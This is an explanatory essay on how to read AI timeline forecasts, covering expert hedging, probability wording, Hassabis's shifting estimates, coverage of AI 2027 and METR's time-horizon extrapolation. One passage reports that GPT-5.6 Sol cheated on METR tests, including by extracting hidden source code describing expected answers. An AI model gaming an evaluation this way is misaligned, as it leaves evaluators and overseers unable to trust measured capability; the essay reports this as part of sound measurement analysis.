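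Other experts say only that something "can" or "could" happen. Marek Rosa, the head of GoodAI, told Robitzski, "I am confident it can happen any day." When the organisers made him pick a year, he said ten years away and added that he really had no idea. The two answers are compatible, because an event that can happen on any day may still be very unlikely on each day. More recently, NDTV's *Superintelligent AI Could Be A Year Away* reported on an October 2026 talk by Alex Turner, a former Google DeepMind researcher, who reportedly said that superintelligent AI (AI that surpasses people across a broad range of tasks) could be a year to 18 months away. A month later, *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026) had a headline with the claim that superintelligence "may arrive as soon as next year", which would be true even if the chance were 1%.

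An estimate can depend on a condition that is easy to miss. In 2018 Goertzel said, "If I'm right, then we already have the core algorithms that we need", and put human-level AI less than ten years away. That date depends on whether he is right about the algorithms. Forecasters sometimes attach conditions deliberately. The AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives dates "conditional on going as fast as is technically feasible", so they are estimates of how soon AI could reach each milestone if nobody chose to slow down. If a forecaster gives a milestone a 60% chance by 2031 on that condition, and thinks the condition has a 50% chance of holding, her overall probability for 2031 is 30% plus the probability that companies or governments slow down and AI still reaches the milestone by then.

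Some experts answer a different question from the one they were asked. In August 2023 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the date depended on the threshold. He thought a model that could pass for a well-educated person in an hour's conversation might be two or three years away. This forecast is fairly clear, but it is about conversation, so we can learn little from it about agency. Hava Siegelmann, who managed research programmes at the American defence agency DARPA, also changed the question when she spoke in Prague. She called general AI "almost a branding" and talked instead about lifelong learning, which she said was close.

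Changing the target can also make an answer more useful. In October 2025 Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, told Patel that the industry was wrong to talk about "the year of agents" and that this would be "the decade of agents". He meant agents that a company could employ much as it would a staff member or an intern. His is one of the few well-known estimates specifically about agents, although Patel titled the episode "AGI is still a decade away".

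Finally, some people refuse to give a number. Irakli Beridze, who led the UN's centre for AI and robotics, said in 2018 that "no one can say with any kind of authority or conviction" when AGI would arrive. But he had just said there was no indication that we were anywhere near it. Presumably he would have given AGI a tiny chance of arriving in 2019, so he had an opinion about dates, and an interviewer could have asked him for more detail.

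Sceptics often criticise someone else's date without giving their own. In January 2026, The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’, expert warns* quoted two of them on *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario in which AI automates its own development in 2027. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus had called it "pure science fiction mumbo jumbo". Fazl Barez, an AI safety researcher at Oxford, disagreed with the timeline and said it remains "an open question" how far away such technology is. We can't tell from these remarks whether either man expects human-level AI in 2032 or 2080. Henry Papadatos, who directs the French organisation SaferAI, questioned the term "AGI". According to Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*, a Romanian report of a Guardian article, he said the term made sense when AI could only play chess or Go, and means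 less now that systems are already fairly general.

Experts sometimes decline to give a number and then give dates anyway. In the February 2024 interview *Demis Hassabis*, Patel asked Hassabis for his timeline. Hassabis replied that he had no specific numbers because there were "so many unknowns and uncertainties". He then said that DeepMind had begun in 2010 as a 20-year project and was on track, and that he "wouldn't be surprised" to see AGI-like systems within the next decade. He therefore gave two dates, 2030 and 2034, but no probability for either.

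### What "a very good chance" means

In April 2026 the podcaster Harry Stebbings asked Hassabis how close we are to AGI, calling it "the worst question". According to the transcript in Versolexis' *Demis Hassabis*, Hassabis said he had "a probability distribution around the timings" and summed it up as "a very good chance" of AGI within five years. He seems to have had numerical probabilities in mind, but he didn't state them.

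Sherman Kent, a senior analyst at the CIA, described the problem with phrases like this in his essay "Words of Estimative Probability" (1964). In 1951 his office told policymakers that an attack on Yugoslavia by the Soviet bloc that year was "a serious possibility". A State Department official asked him what odds he had in mind. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, which startled the official, who had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked the colleagues who had agreed on the wording. Their odds ranged from 80 to 20 against an attack to 80 to 20 in favour.

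Kent proposed a fixed vocabulary in which "almost certain" meant about 93%, "probable" about 75% and "chances about even" about 50%. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) later adopted a similar scale, in which "likely" means a probability above 66% and "very likely" means above 90%.

Readers often misinterpret probability words even when a published scale defines them. In 2009, the psychologist David Budescu and colleagues gave volunteers sentences from an IPCC report and asked what probabilities the authors meant. The volunteers' numbers often fell outside the official ranges, even when they had the guide in front of them, and their existing views about climate change affected their answers. In 2014, Budescu's group reported a larger study in 24 countries, where readers interpreted the statements as probabilities closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. Printing the numerical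 range beside the word brought readers' numbers closer to the official ones.

Interviews about AI have no agreed scale, so the problem is probably worse there. If the climate results carry over, a reader who thinks AI is overhyped will take "a very good chance" to mean a lower number than a reader who is worried about AI would.

### From one probability to several dates

Some experts do give a probability, such as "50% within ten years". An interviewer can infer very little from this about the next three or five years without knowing how the expert spreads her probability over time.

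Suppose Priya, Tom and Lena all say "50% within ten years". Priya thinks human-level agency requires a breakthrough that has the same chance of coming each year until it happens. If that yearly chance is *p*, the chance that ten years pass without it is (1 − *p*)¹⁰, which equals 50% when *p* is about 6.7%. The chance that it happens within three years is then 1 − 0.933³, or about 19%, and within five years about 29%.

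Tom extends a steady trend that reaches human level in ten years, and he thinks he could be off by a few years in either direction. His forecast is a bell curve centred on year ten with a standard deviation of three years. Year three is 2.3 standard deviations before the centre, so he gives only about a 1% chance of reaching human level by then, and about 5% by year five.

Lena thinks current methods will either succeed in the next five years or stall. She gives them an 8% chance of succeeding in each of those years, and gives everything else one percentage point a year for the foreseeable future.

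| | Within 3 years | Within 5 years | Within 10 years | Within 20 years | In years 6 to 10, if it hasn't happened by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Priya (constant chance) | 19% | 29% | 50% | 75% | 29% |
| Tom (bell curve) | 1% | 5% | 50% | Over 99% | 47% |
| Lena (soon or much later) | 27% | 45% | 50% | 60% | 9% |

Tom's and Lena's forecasts are completely different for a government deciding whether to prepare for human-level agents in the next three years, although a newspaper would report both as "ten years".

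They would also answer differently if five years passed and nothing happened. Tom would say about five years. Priya would still say ten, because she thinks the breakthrough gets no closer as time passes. Lena would say nearly thirty, because the approach she expected to work would have failed. In his 2024 interview with Patel, Hassabis mentioned the old joke, usually told to mock forecasters, that ambitious technologies are "always 20 years away". Somebody with Priya's view could repeat the same number for decades without being inconsistent.

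The conversion is even less certain when an expert states the chance in words. One listener might take Hassabis's "very good chance" within five years to mean 60%, and another might take it to mean 90%. If both assume a constant yearly chance, the first would get 42% within three years and 84% within ten, while the second would get 75% and 99%.

An interviewer could learn most of what is missing by asking a few more questions:

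- **What is the chance within three years, within five, within ten and within twenty?** This tells Priya, Tom and Lena apart at once.
- **Suppose it is five years from now and it hasn't happened. How far away would you say it was then?** This does the same job for people who dislike giving probabilities.
- **Which single year is most likely, and by which year is it as likely as not to have happened?** Priya's most likely year is next year, even though she gives it a chance of less than 7%.
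- **What is the chance that it never happens?** Someone who gives "never" 40% and someone who gives it nothing can share a median date.
- **What would you have to see a machine do before you agreed that it had happened?** Two people who both say 50% may have different machines in mind.
- **Are you assuming that there is no war, ban or deliberate slowdown, and how likely is that?** This turns a conditional forecast into an ordinary one.

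These questions take perhaps five minutes. The second and fifth are probably best for an interviewer who has time for only two, because an expert can answer both without arithmetic.

### Hassabis's answers from 2024 to 2026

Hassabis has answered the question often enough to show how one expert's estimate changes. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* includes an answer from December 2025. At Davos in January 2026, he gave his most detailed account of what AGI would have to do, which is transcribed in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI’s Next Breakthroughs* (Kantrowitz, 2026). He spoke to the news site Axios in May for *DeepMind CEO* (Axios, 2026), and in June he appeared at Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026). *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (澎湃新闻, 2026), from the Chinese news site The Paper, later reported the number he gave at Stanford.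 His most recent answer is in a Wall Street Journal profile from October, which appears in Mint as *Why AI’s deepest mind believes the world is about to change radically*.

| Date | Answer | Years implied | What the target was | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feb 2024 | "Wouldn't be surprised" within a decade | By 2034 | "AGI-like systems" | Patel |
| Jan 2025 | Three to five years | 2028–2030 | All human cognitive capabilities, including inventing scientific hypotheses | Kantrowitz |
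| Dec 2025 | Five to ten years | 2030–2035 | AGI, no definition reported | Tom's Guide |
| Jan 2026 | Five to ten years | 2031–2036 | All of these, plus founding new genres of art and physical skill | Kantrowitz |
| Apr 2026 | "A very good chance" within five years | By 2031 | All the cognitive capabilities of the human mind | Versolexis |
| May 2026 | Around 2030, possibly 2029 | 2029–2030 | AGI, no definition reported | Axios |
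| Jun 2026 | Three to five years, within a year either way | 2029–2031, or 2028–2032 with the margin | AGI, no definition reported | 澎湃新闻 |
| Oct 2026 | Two to three years | 2028–2029 | The full cognitive range of the human brain | Mint |

In October 2026 he said, "I'm updating nearer and nearer." His estimate did move nearer during 2026. Between January and October, the start of his range moved more than two years earlier and the end more than six. But the October range falls entirely inside the one he gave in January 2025. If he had kept that earlier estimate, he would have been saying "one to three years" by October 2026.

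How much Hassabis's estimate seems to have changed therefore depends on which earlier answer a journalist compares it with. Mint compares October's figure with the "three to five years" that he gave "earlier this year", which makes the change look modest. Starting from January's "five to ten years" would make it look dramatic, and starting from 2025 would make it nearly disappear. The Decoder's *Deepmind CEO Hassabis says AGI will hit like ten industrial revolutions* describes his view in April as unchanged since 2010, when his co-founder Shane Legg predicted that AGI would take 20 years. Most of the answers in the table are within a year or two of 2030, except the two from the winter of 2025–26.

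Hassabis's definition may explain part of that exception. He almost always defines AGI as a system with all the cognitive capabilities humans have, and in January 2026 he stressed, "and I mean all". But he also required more than usual in that interview. He said an AGI would have to produce a theory like general relativity, create a new genre of art as Picasso did, and match athletes' control of their bodies, and that robotics was still "way off" that level of physical skill. The October profile mentions only cognitive abilities. If he had stopped counting physical skill, his date would have become earlier even if his expectations of AI had not changed, but neither interview makes clear whether he had.

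Journalists also loosen the definition of AGI. Mint reports that Hassabis requires all of the brain's capabilities. In *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*, Kanchwala (2026) turned this into "human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities", which an AI could reach much sooner.

The October range is also strangely narrow, at only a year wide. At Davos Hassabis thought that AGI probably needed "one or two more big breakthroughs", such as a way for models to keep learning after training. A year earlier, he had listed reasoning, planning and long-term memory as missing. The forum post *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what's still needed* collects these lists. Nobody can predict the timing of breakthroughs so precisely. If AGI had a constant yearly chance of arriving and a median date two and a half years away, the middle 80% of the probability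 would run from about five months to more than eight years. Perhaps he now thinks that most of the breakthroughs have happened. Or "two to three years" may be his guess at the middle of a much wider distribution, which is how many people use a range in conversation.

Headlines remove the remaining uncertainty. Two to three years from October 2026 is October 2028 to October 2029, so "by 2028" in Tom's Guide's headline covers only the first few months of his range. Similarly, NDTV's headline included Turner's one year but not his 18 months.

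### How a most likely year became a prediction

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) tells the story of an imaginary AI company month by month. In 2027, the company's systems learn to do all of its programming, speed up their own development and become superintelligent before the year ends. Many readers took the title to mean that the forecasters thought this would probably happen by 2027, even though they had published their uncertainty.

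AI 2027's lead author, the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, had a median date of 2027 when the project began. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, co-author Eli Lifland recalls that the scenario started out near Kokotajlo's median, which had moved later by the time they published. Another co-author, Scott Alexander, told readers at the launch, in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, that Kokotajlo's median had moved to 2028. He wrote that the team kept 2027 because Kokotajlo still considered it the single most likely year and "because it would be annoying to change". Other members of the team had later medians. Alexander suggested treating the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning he saw roughly a one-in-five chance of events moving at least that quickly.

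Even people who discuss these forecasts for a living can mix up modal and median dates. In his interview with Hassabis, Patel said that Legg's modal date was 2028, then added, "I think that's maybe his median."

The confusion caused the most trouble after the AI Futures Project released a new forecasting model at the end of December 2025, when several newspapers reported that Kokotajlo had postponed his prediction. The team replied in January 2026 with *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, which identifies three recurring errors. Some articles implied that the team had been confident about 2027. Others compared the old modal date with new medians or with the new model's output. Several also attributed the dates on the model's website to Kokotajlo, but the default settings reflected the views of Lifland, whose median date for AGI was then about four years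 later than Kokotajlo's.

The correction also gives both men's median dates for AGI, defined here as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually every cognitive task. Some of the earliest entries were reconstructed from old comments.

| When they made the forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2029, then 2027 by December | 2050 |
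| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 (*AI 2027* appears) | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

On a like-for-like comparison, Kokotajlo's median moved about two and a half years later in the nine months after publication. That is a large change, and the newspapers were right that his timeline had lengthened. But it is much smaller than the seven-year gap between the 2027 in the title and the 2034 in many of the articles.

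The figure of 2034 was for superintelligence, which comes after both automated coding and AGI. The Independent wrote that the new model predicted "about a three-year delay", with superintelligence in 2034. But it also said that the original scenario reached superintelligence in 2027, seven years earlier, so the three-year delay and the 2034 date can't describe the same milestone. Capacity's *Former OpenAI researcher pushes back AGI timeline* called 2027 the scenario's "central estimate", which most readers would understand as a median, whereas the Guardian article that Antena 3 summarised said it was only the most likely date. The Guardian's headline, which survives in Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, was about human extinction. But Kokotajlo had mainly revised his forecast for when AI could write software by itself, and The Independent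 noted that the new model gave no date for extinction.

The coverage also got the timing wrong. The Independent quoted a post on X in which Kokotajlo wrote that "things seem to be going somewhat slower than the AI 2027 scenario", and said he was "explaining the revision" of late December. But the AI Futures Project dates this post to November, and his median had already moved in February 2025 and again in August. Readers in January therefore learned of a sudden retreat, although Kokotajlo had been publicly changing his mind in small steps for almost a year.

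The AI Futures Project deserves some of the blame. It put a single year in the title, although its forecast was a probability distribution over many years, and it added a note about modes and medians to the opening page only in November 2025, more than seven months after publication. It concedes that it hadn't displayed its old medians or its new modal date very prominently. One reader who commented on the correction suggested choosing a fixed set of probability words, as Kent had.

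### Honest and self-interested reasons for hedging

Hedging is often accurate. Priya's 80% range runs from about a year and a half to more than thirty years, so naming a single date would make her sound more certain than she is. An expert who asks what "human-level" means may be trying to help, since the answer depends so much on the definition.

But hedges also protect reputations, because nobody can show that "it could happen any day" was wrong. A researcher who says 2029 may have to explain herself in 2030. The coverage of *AI 2027* gives experts another reason to stay vague. Kokotajlo, unlike Marcus and Barez, published dated forecasts, and when he openly revised them he got headlines about delaying the apocalypse.

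A company that needs investors and recruits benefits from short timelines, and one that wants to announce success benefits from an easy definition of AGI. At Davos, Kantrowitz told Hassabis that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wished everyone could agree that we had already "whooshed by" AGI. "I'm sure he does wish that," Hassabis replied, and he objected to turning AGI into a marketing term "for commercial gain". His objection was fair, but he was talking about a competitor, whose achievements look smaller under a demanding definition. Hassabis gave his longest recent estimates that same winter.

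He also has political reasons. Tom's Guide reports that he acknowledged using urgent language partly to make governments, economists and the public take the technology seriously. Someone with that aim might mention the early end of his range more often than the late end, even if he believed everything he said.

None of this shows that any particular estimate is wrong. Company leaders' short-range forecasts have recently been only slightly too optimistic, according to Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. People without a product to sell have biases too. Lifland says in the AI Futures Project post that in 2021 he assumed people interested in AI were disposed towards short timelines, and corrected for it. By mid-2024 his own median had fallen to 2035. He has forgotten exactly why, but thinks it was at least partly because he had been spending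 time with people who expected AGI soon. His account doesn't show whether they had good arguments or he just got used to hearing early dates.

When experts' motives are unclear, it can help to look at what they do. Hassabis proposed a test like this at Davos when he asked why a company that thought AGI was around the corner would bother with advertising. Kokotajlo does better on this test than most. In February 2024 he wrote, "I expect to need the money sometime in the next 3 years", because he gave AGI about a 50% chance of arriving in that time. This is good evidence that he meant what he said, although by January 2026 his median had moved to December 2030. An interviewer could ask other experts whether their forecasts have changed how they save, what they tell their children to study or which projects they start. Some will have changed nothing, and they may have a good reason. An expert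 who gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving within five years still needs a pension for the equally likely case that it takes longer.

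## Can the growing length of AI agents' tasks be turned into a date?

A forecaster can measure how fast AI agents are improving and extend the trend, instead of asking experts for a date. Most people who try this use METR's chart of time horizons. An agent's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Time horizons have grown from a few seconds in 2020 to many hours in 2026. According to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?*, AI researchers and Wall Street investors study the chart for signs that the AI boom is speeding up or tapering off.

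### How METR measures a time horizon

METR starts with a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each is self-contained, and a program can check the result. The tasks take a person anywhere from a few seconds to about 30 hours. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) describes one that takes about eight hours, in which a programmer speeds up a tool for testing trading strategies by writing code for a graphics processor.

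METR then times people on the tasks. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it hires professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average, usually gives them the same instructions and tools as the AI agents, and asks them to work as quickly as possible. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of the people who succeed. If one person takes two hours and another takes eight, the task counts as four hours long. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses experts' estimates or the times from its own quality checks.

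Next, an AI agent attempts each task six times, and METR's staff review any runs that look like cheating. METR then fits a logistic curve to the results, which gives the agent's chance of success on a task that takes a person *t* hours:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^*k*)

Here *h* is the 50% horizon, because the formula gives one half when *t* equals *h*, and *k* describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is the task length at which the formula gives 80%.

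Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview has a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours and an 80% horizon of about 3.1 hours. If we treat both figures as exact, *k* is about 0.84 and the curve gives these chances of success:

| Time the task takes a person | 4 minutes | 1 hour | 3.1 hours | 16 hours | 40 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the agent succeeds | 99% | 91% | 80% | 50% | 32% |

The 50% chance is an average over tasks of that length, and the chance of success on individual tasks can be much higher or lower. METR looked at how GPT-5, whose horizon was then about 2 hours and 17 minutes, did on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours. The model always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

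A 16-hour horizon refers to the time a person would need for the task, and agents usually finish several times faster. METR counts a task as long only if it is hard to split into shorter ones. A thousand one-hour maths problems therefore still count as a one-hour task, while debugging a complicated system can count as a long one because each fix reveals the next problem.

Finally, METR plots the horizons of leading models against their release dates and fits an exponential trend to estimate the doubling time, which is how long the horizon takes to double. In its January 2026 release of the current task set, Time Horizon 1.1, METR (2026) estimated a doubling time of 89 days since 2024 and about 196 days since 2019.

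### Why the latest figures are so uncertain

METR warns that it can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours with this task set. Only five of the 228 tasks are that long, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. To find where an agent's success rate falls to 50%, METR needs plenty of tasks that the agent fails, and it is running out of them. Estimates of how long people take are also less reliable for long tasks. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, says METR more often has to guess those times instead of measuring them.

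The problem was already obvious with Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. METR estimated its horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have changed the estimate to something like 8 or 20 hours.

Longer tasks would help, but they are expensive. METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour, so Lee calculates that one person's attempt at a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000. Experienced programmers might also have to leave their jobs to do it.

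Cheating makes the figures even harder to interpret. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same basic agent software. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gives Sol a horizon of 11.3 hours, but counting it as success gives more than 270 hours. Buntz (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record*, reports that leaving out the attempts in which Sol cheated gives 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR considered none of these numbers robust.

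METR published an update on 20 November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) says the update adds tasks estimated to take people far longer than the original ones, and some that are more open-ended. The word "estimated" suggests that METR didn't time people on all of the new tasks. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, citing The Information, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the doubling time is roughly 3.6 months. These figures are rounded and third-hand, but they are the most recent values for the chart.

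### From a horizon to a date

If the horizon keeps doubling at a constant rate, the wait until it reaches any target is:

years to target = log₂(target ÷ current horizon) × doubling time in years

The logarithm is the number of doublings needed. Suppose the target is a task that takes one person a working year, or about 2,000 hours. Starting from 16 hours, the horizon has to grow 125-fold, which takes just under seven doublings, since seven would be a 128-fold increase. If the horizon doubles every four months, that takes about 28 months, or 2.3 years.

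The table gives the number of years for three starting points. It assumes that the reported working week for Astra means 40 hours at 50% success.

| Starting horizon | Doublings needed | Doubling every 89 days | Every 4 months | Every 196 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 hours, 50% success (Mythos Preview, spring 2026) | 7.0 | 1.7 | 2.3 | 3.7 |
| 3.1 hours, 80% success (Mythos Preview, spring 2026) | 9.3 | 2.3 | 3.1 | 5.0 |
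| 40 hours, 50% success (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) | 5.6 | 1.4 | 1.9 | 3.0 |

Counting from spring 2026, the first row gives dates between about the end of 2027 and the start of 2030. Requiring 80% success moves these to between summer 2028 and spring 2031. If the 80% horizon is nearer four hours, as Naam says in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, the 80% dates come less than three months earlier. Starting from Astra and using the reported doubling time of 3.6 months gives about May 2028.

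The uncertainty in METR's measurements affects these dates less than its size suggests. The interval for Opus 4.6 covers a 13-fold range, which is 3.7 doublings, or about 15 months if the horizon doubles every four months. The dates vary more for Sol. Its lowest estimate puts the work-year target about two and a half years away, and its highest less than a year away. At the top of the interval for the 71-hour estimate, Sol could already do tasks that take a person more than five years.

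The choice of target also matters little. A target of ten working years instead of one adds 3.3 doublings, or about 13 months at the same rate. The doubling time matters much more because it is multiplied by the number of doublings needed. When METR first published its trend in March 2025, the best horizon was about an hour and was doubling about every seven months. The same formula would then have given mid-2031, three years later than May 2028, mostly because the doubling was slower.

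### Has the doubling time been constant?

In August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) put the horizon's doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. Lee's list of horizons also shows the doubling time getting shorter. The horizon grew from four minutes with GPT-4 in March 2023 to 40 minutes with OpenAI's o1 in December 2024, doubling about every six months. It then reached 12 hours with Opus 4.6 in February 2026, doubling about every three and a half months.

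The acceleration is probably more than noise. The research group Epoch AI fitted several types of curve to four measures of AI capability and checked how well each curve predicted data left out of the fit. Three of the four measures, including METR's 50% horizon, showed strong evidence of acceleration. Epoch AI attributes this to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI released the first of them, o1, in late 2024.

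The acceleration might not last if a new training method caused it. AI companies have been spending a growing share of their computing power on reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from the ones it gets right. They can't raise that share forever. They could also run short of chips, electricity or money. But better AI might speed up AI research and shorten the doubling time further.

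METR also compared different curves and found that an exponential fitted its data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which rises faster than any exponential. It rejects an S-shaped curve, which would eventually level off, because it hasn't seen any slowdown and would have to guess the height of the plateau. These are good reasons not to fit such a curve, but they don't make a plateau unlikely, because the early part of an S-curve looks like an exponential, as METR points out.

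The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus calls this kind of extrapolation the "trillion pound baby fallacy". A baby that doubles its weight in four months won't keep doubling it at that rate until college. Marcus is right in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that the horizon can't double forever. But the forecasts above need only six to ten more doublings, and the horizon doubled about ten times between GPT-4 and the reported figure for Astra. We can't tell from his argument whether the trend will stop before or after the horizon reaches 2,000 hours.

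A gradual change in the doubling time can matter as much as a sudden stop. Suppose the horizon must double seven times and the first doubling takes four months. If every doubling takes four months, the total is 28 months. If each takes 10% longer than the one before, the total is 38 months, and if each takes 20% longer, it is 52. If each takes 10% less time, it is 21. METR's data can't yet distinguish between these possibilities. Megan Kinniment of METR told IEEE Spectrum that METR's dates "are just extrapolating the trend that we see on our task suite", without considering real-world factors or changes in how fast companies add computing power.

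### Are the human times reliable?

In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin thinks we can learn almost nothing from the chart about whether AI will replace knowledge workers. One of his main objections is to the people METR timed. In the original study, METR used 286 successful attempts on the 97 tasks that make up most of the chart, about three per task. It recruited people mainly through its employees' professional networks.

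Witkin also objects that METR paid the people it timed by the hour, so they earned more by working slowly. But they also received bonuses for success and speed. Suppose the rate is $80 an hour and the average time on a task is four hours. Someone would earn $80 by taking an extra hour, but a $320 bonus by being the fastest. Working slowly would therefore pay only for people who doubted they would be the fastest, as some probably did.

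METR agrees that its times are probably too long, though for a different reason. The people it hires know less about each task than someone who does similar work every day. It recommends thinking of a two-hour task as two hours of work for a new employee or a freelancer.

If METR's task times are all wrong by the same factor, the date hardly changes. If every task takes half as long as METR thinks, for example, all the horizons halve but the doubling time stays the same, so the date moves only one doubling later, which is about four months. An error that grows with the length of the task would be more serious. Suppose METR has the right times for one-minute tasks but overestimates those for 16-hour tasks by a factor of four. Part of the measured growth in the horizon would then come from this error, and the true doubling time would be longer. Three people per task are too few to rule this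 out, particularly when many of the longest times are guesses.

Witkin is also concerned that models may have seen the answers. METR acknowledges that about a third of the tasks in HCAST, the collection those 97 come from, have public solutions. Witkin estimates that almost two-thirds of the tasks on the chart carry some risk of contamination, counting those where the task is public but the solution isn't. Memorised answers would make every recent model look better, but they would distort the doubling time only if newer models had memorised more than older ones. That is plausible, but nobody has shown it.

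Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis make a more basic objection in *The latest AI scaling graph*. They praise the care METR took over its problems but argue that the time a person needs for a task is a poor measure of its difficulty. People can count the letters in a word in seconds, for example, but language models were notoriously bad at it. In 2026 Marcus said he did not think a 16-hour horizon in software showed that Mythos could watch a new two-hour film and discuss its plot sensibly. METR doesn't claim that it does, and says in its FAQ that a two-hour horizon does not mean an AI can do everything a person can do in two hours.

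### Is 50% success enough?

Marcus also thinks that 50% is too low a bar, since the main problem with these systems has been their reliability. Whether he is right depends on whether someone catches the failures. An agent that succeeds half the time can save a programmer a lot of work if she reviews everything it produces, but it's useless if its work goes directly to customers.

METR replies that measuring a 99% horizon would require many more tasks, that these tasks would have to be very short, and that a few faulty ones could ruin the result. It expects horizons at higher success rates to follow a similar trend because those at 50% and 80% have.

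On the curve for Mythos Preview, the 99% horizon would be about four minutes, 230 times shorter than the 50% horizon. That gap is nearly eight doublings. If the horizon doubles every four months and the curve keeps its shape, an employer who needs 99% reliability would have to wait about two and a half years longer than one who accepts 50%. The four-minute figure is rough, because METR has measured little at that end of the curve. A faulty task that nobody can complete would make the agent look unreliable, and a few lucky successes on long tasks would change the slope.

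### Would a year-long task show human-level agency?

The formula also assumes that a machine with a 2,000-hour horizon would have human-level agency. METR itself gives good reason to doubt this. It warns that even an eight-hour horizon wouldn't mean that AI could automate all jobs, because its test tasks come from a few fields, assume little background knowledge and are much "cleaner" than most real work.

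Witkin lists differences between METR's tasks and real work that METR described in its original paper. A program scores every task, so agents need little judgement about what a good result would look like. They don't have to cooperate or compete with anyone, and they rarely have to conserve a limited resource. A single mistake rarely ruins the work, and the situation usually changes only when the agent acts. People who pursue a goal for a year have to deal with all of these difficulties. Agency includes adjusting when circumstances change, so these tasks leave out part of what we want to measure.

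METR scored its tasks for this kind of messiness, using 16 factors. No model in the original study succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half. Witkin thinks this should have been the headline result. But those models are now old, and a low score at one time is little evidence of the rate of improvement. METR also found that performance was improving at a similar rate on the messier and less messy tasks. If so, messiness delays the date without changing the doubling time. But a program could score even the messier tasks, so they were messy only by METR's standards.

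METR has also found that agents do substantially worse when people judge their work as a whole instead of running automatic tests. Newsroom America reports that, for the November update, METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and that METR's employees considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Both tasks involve deciding what is worth doing or what counts as good, which an agent would need to do often in a year of independent work.

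This fits with how companies train agents. Reinforcement learning works best when a computer can check the answer quickly, as in programming and mathematics. It is harder to use for teaching an agent to choose a research direction, because it may take years to find out whether the choice was right. METR's chart may therefore show the abilities that are improving fastest. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the more open-ended tests and said he wasn't surprised that models did badly on them.

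Agents are also better in some fields than in others. METR found similar exponential trends outside software but very different horizons, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to vary by several orders of magnitude. If human-level agency means matching people at everything, its date depends on the skill that takes longest to reach human level. An important skill that lags behind software by a factor of 1,000 would need ten extra doublings to catch up, which would take more than three years at four months per doubling and more than five at 196 days.

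A 2,000-hour task is in one respect too demanding a target, because most people never do a single task that takes a year and can't be divided. They do a series of shorter jobs, take notes and ask colleagues for help. An agent with a one-month horizon might be able to work the same way and replace many of them. Kinniment gave another reason to care about shorter targets. When asked what models could do with a 167-hour horizon, about a working month, she said the big concern was that they could accelerate AI research itself. That horizon is only about two doublings from 40 hours.

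Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* argued in 2025 that METR's study provided little information about AGI beyond evidence against the most aggressive forecasts. The study still seems to provide little information about AGI, but the evidence against those forecasts has weakened because the doubling time has fallen so much since then.

### How long are the tasks that AI completes in real work?

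Ramez Naam, a technology writer, argues that forecasters no longer need to rely on benchmarks. In September 2026 OpenAI published monthly data on how often its AI completed tasks of different lengths inside the company. Google DeepMind published a similar chart for a single period when it released Gemini 4 Argon. In November OpenAI extended its series and revised its method.

Naam puts the 80% horizon in this work at about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. His OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous or impossible tasks from researchers and for errors in the AI's tools.

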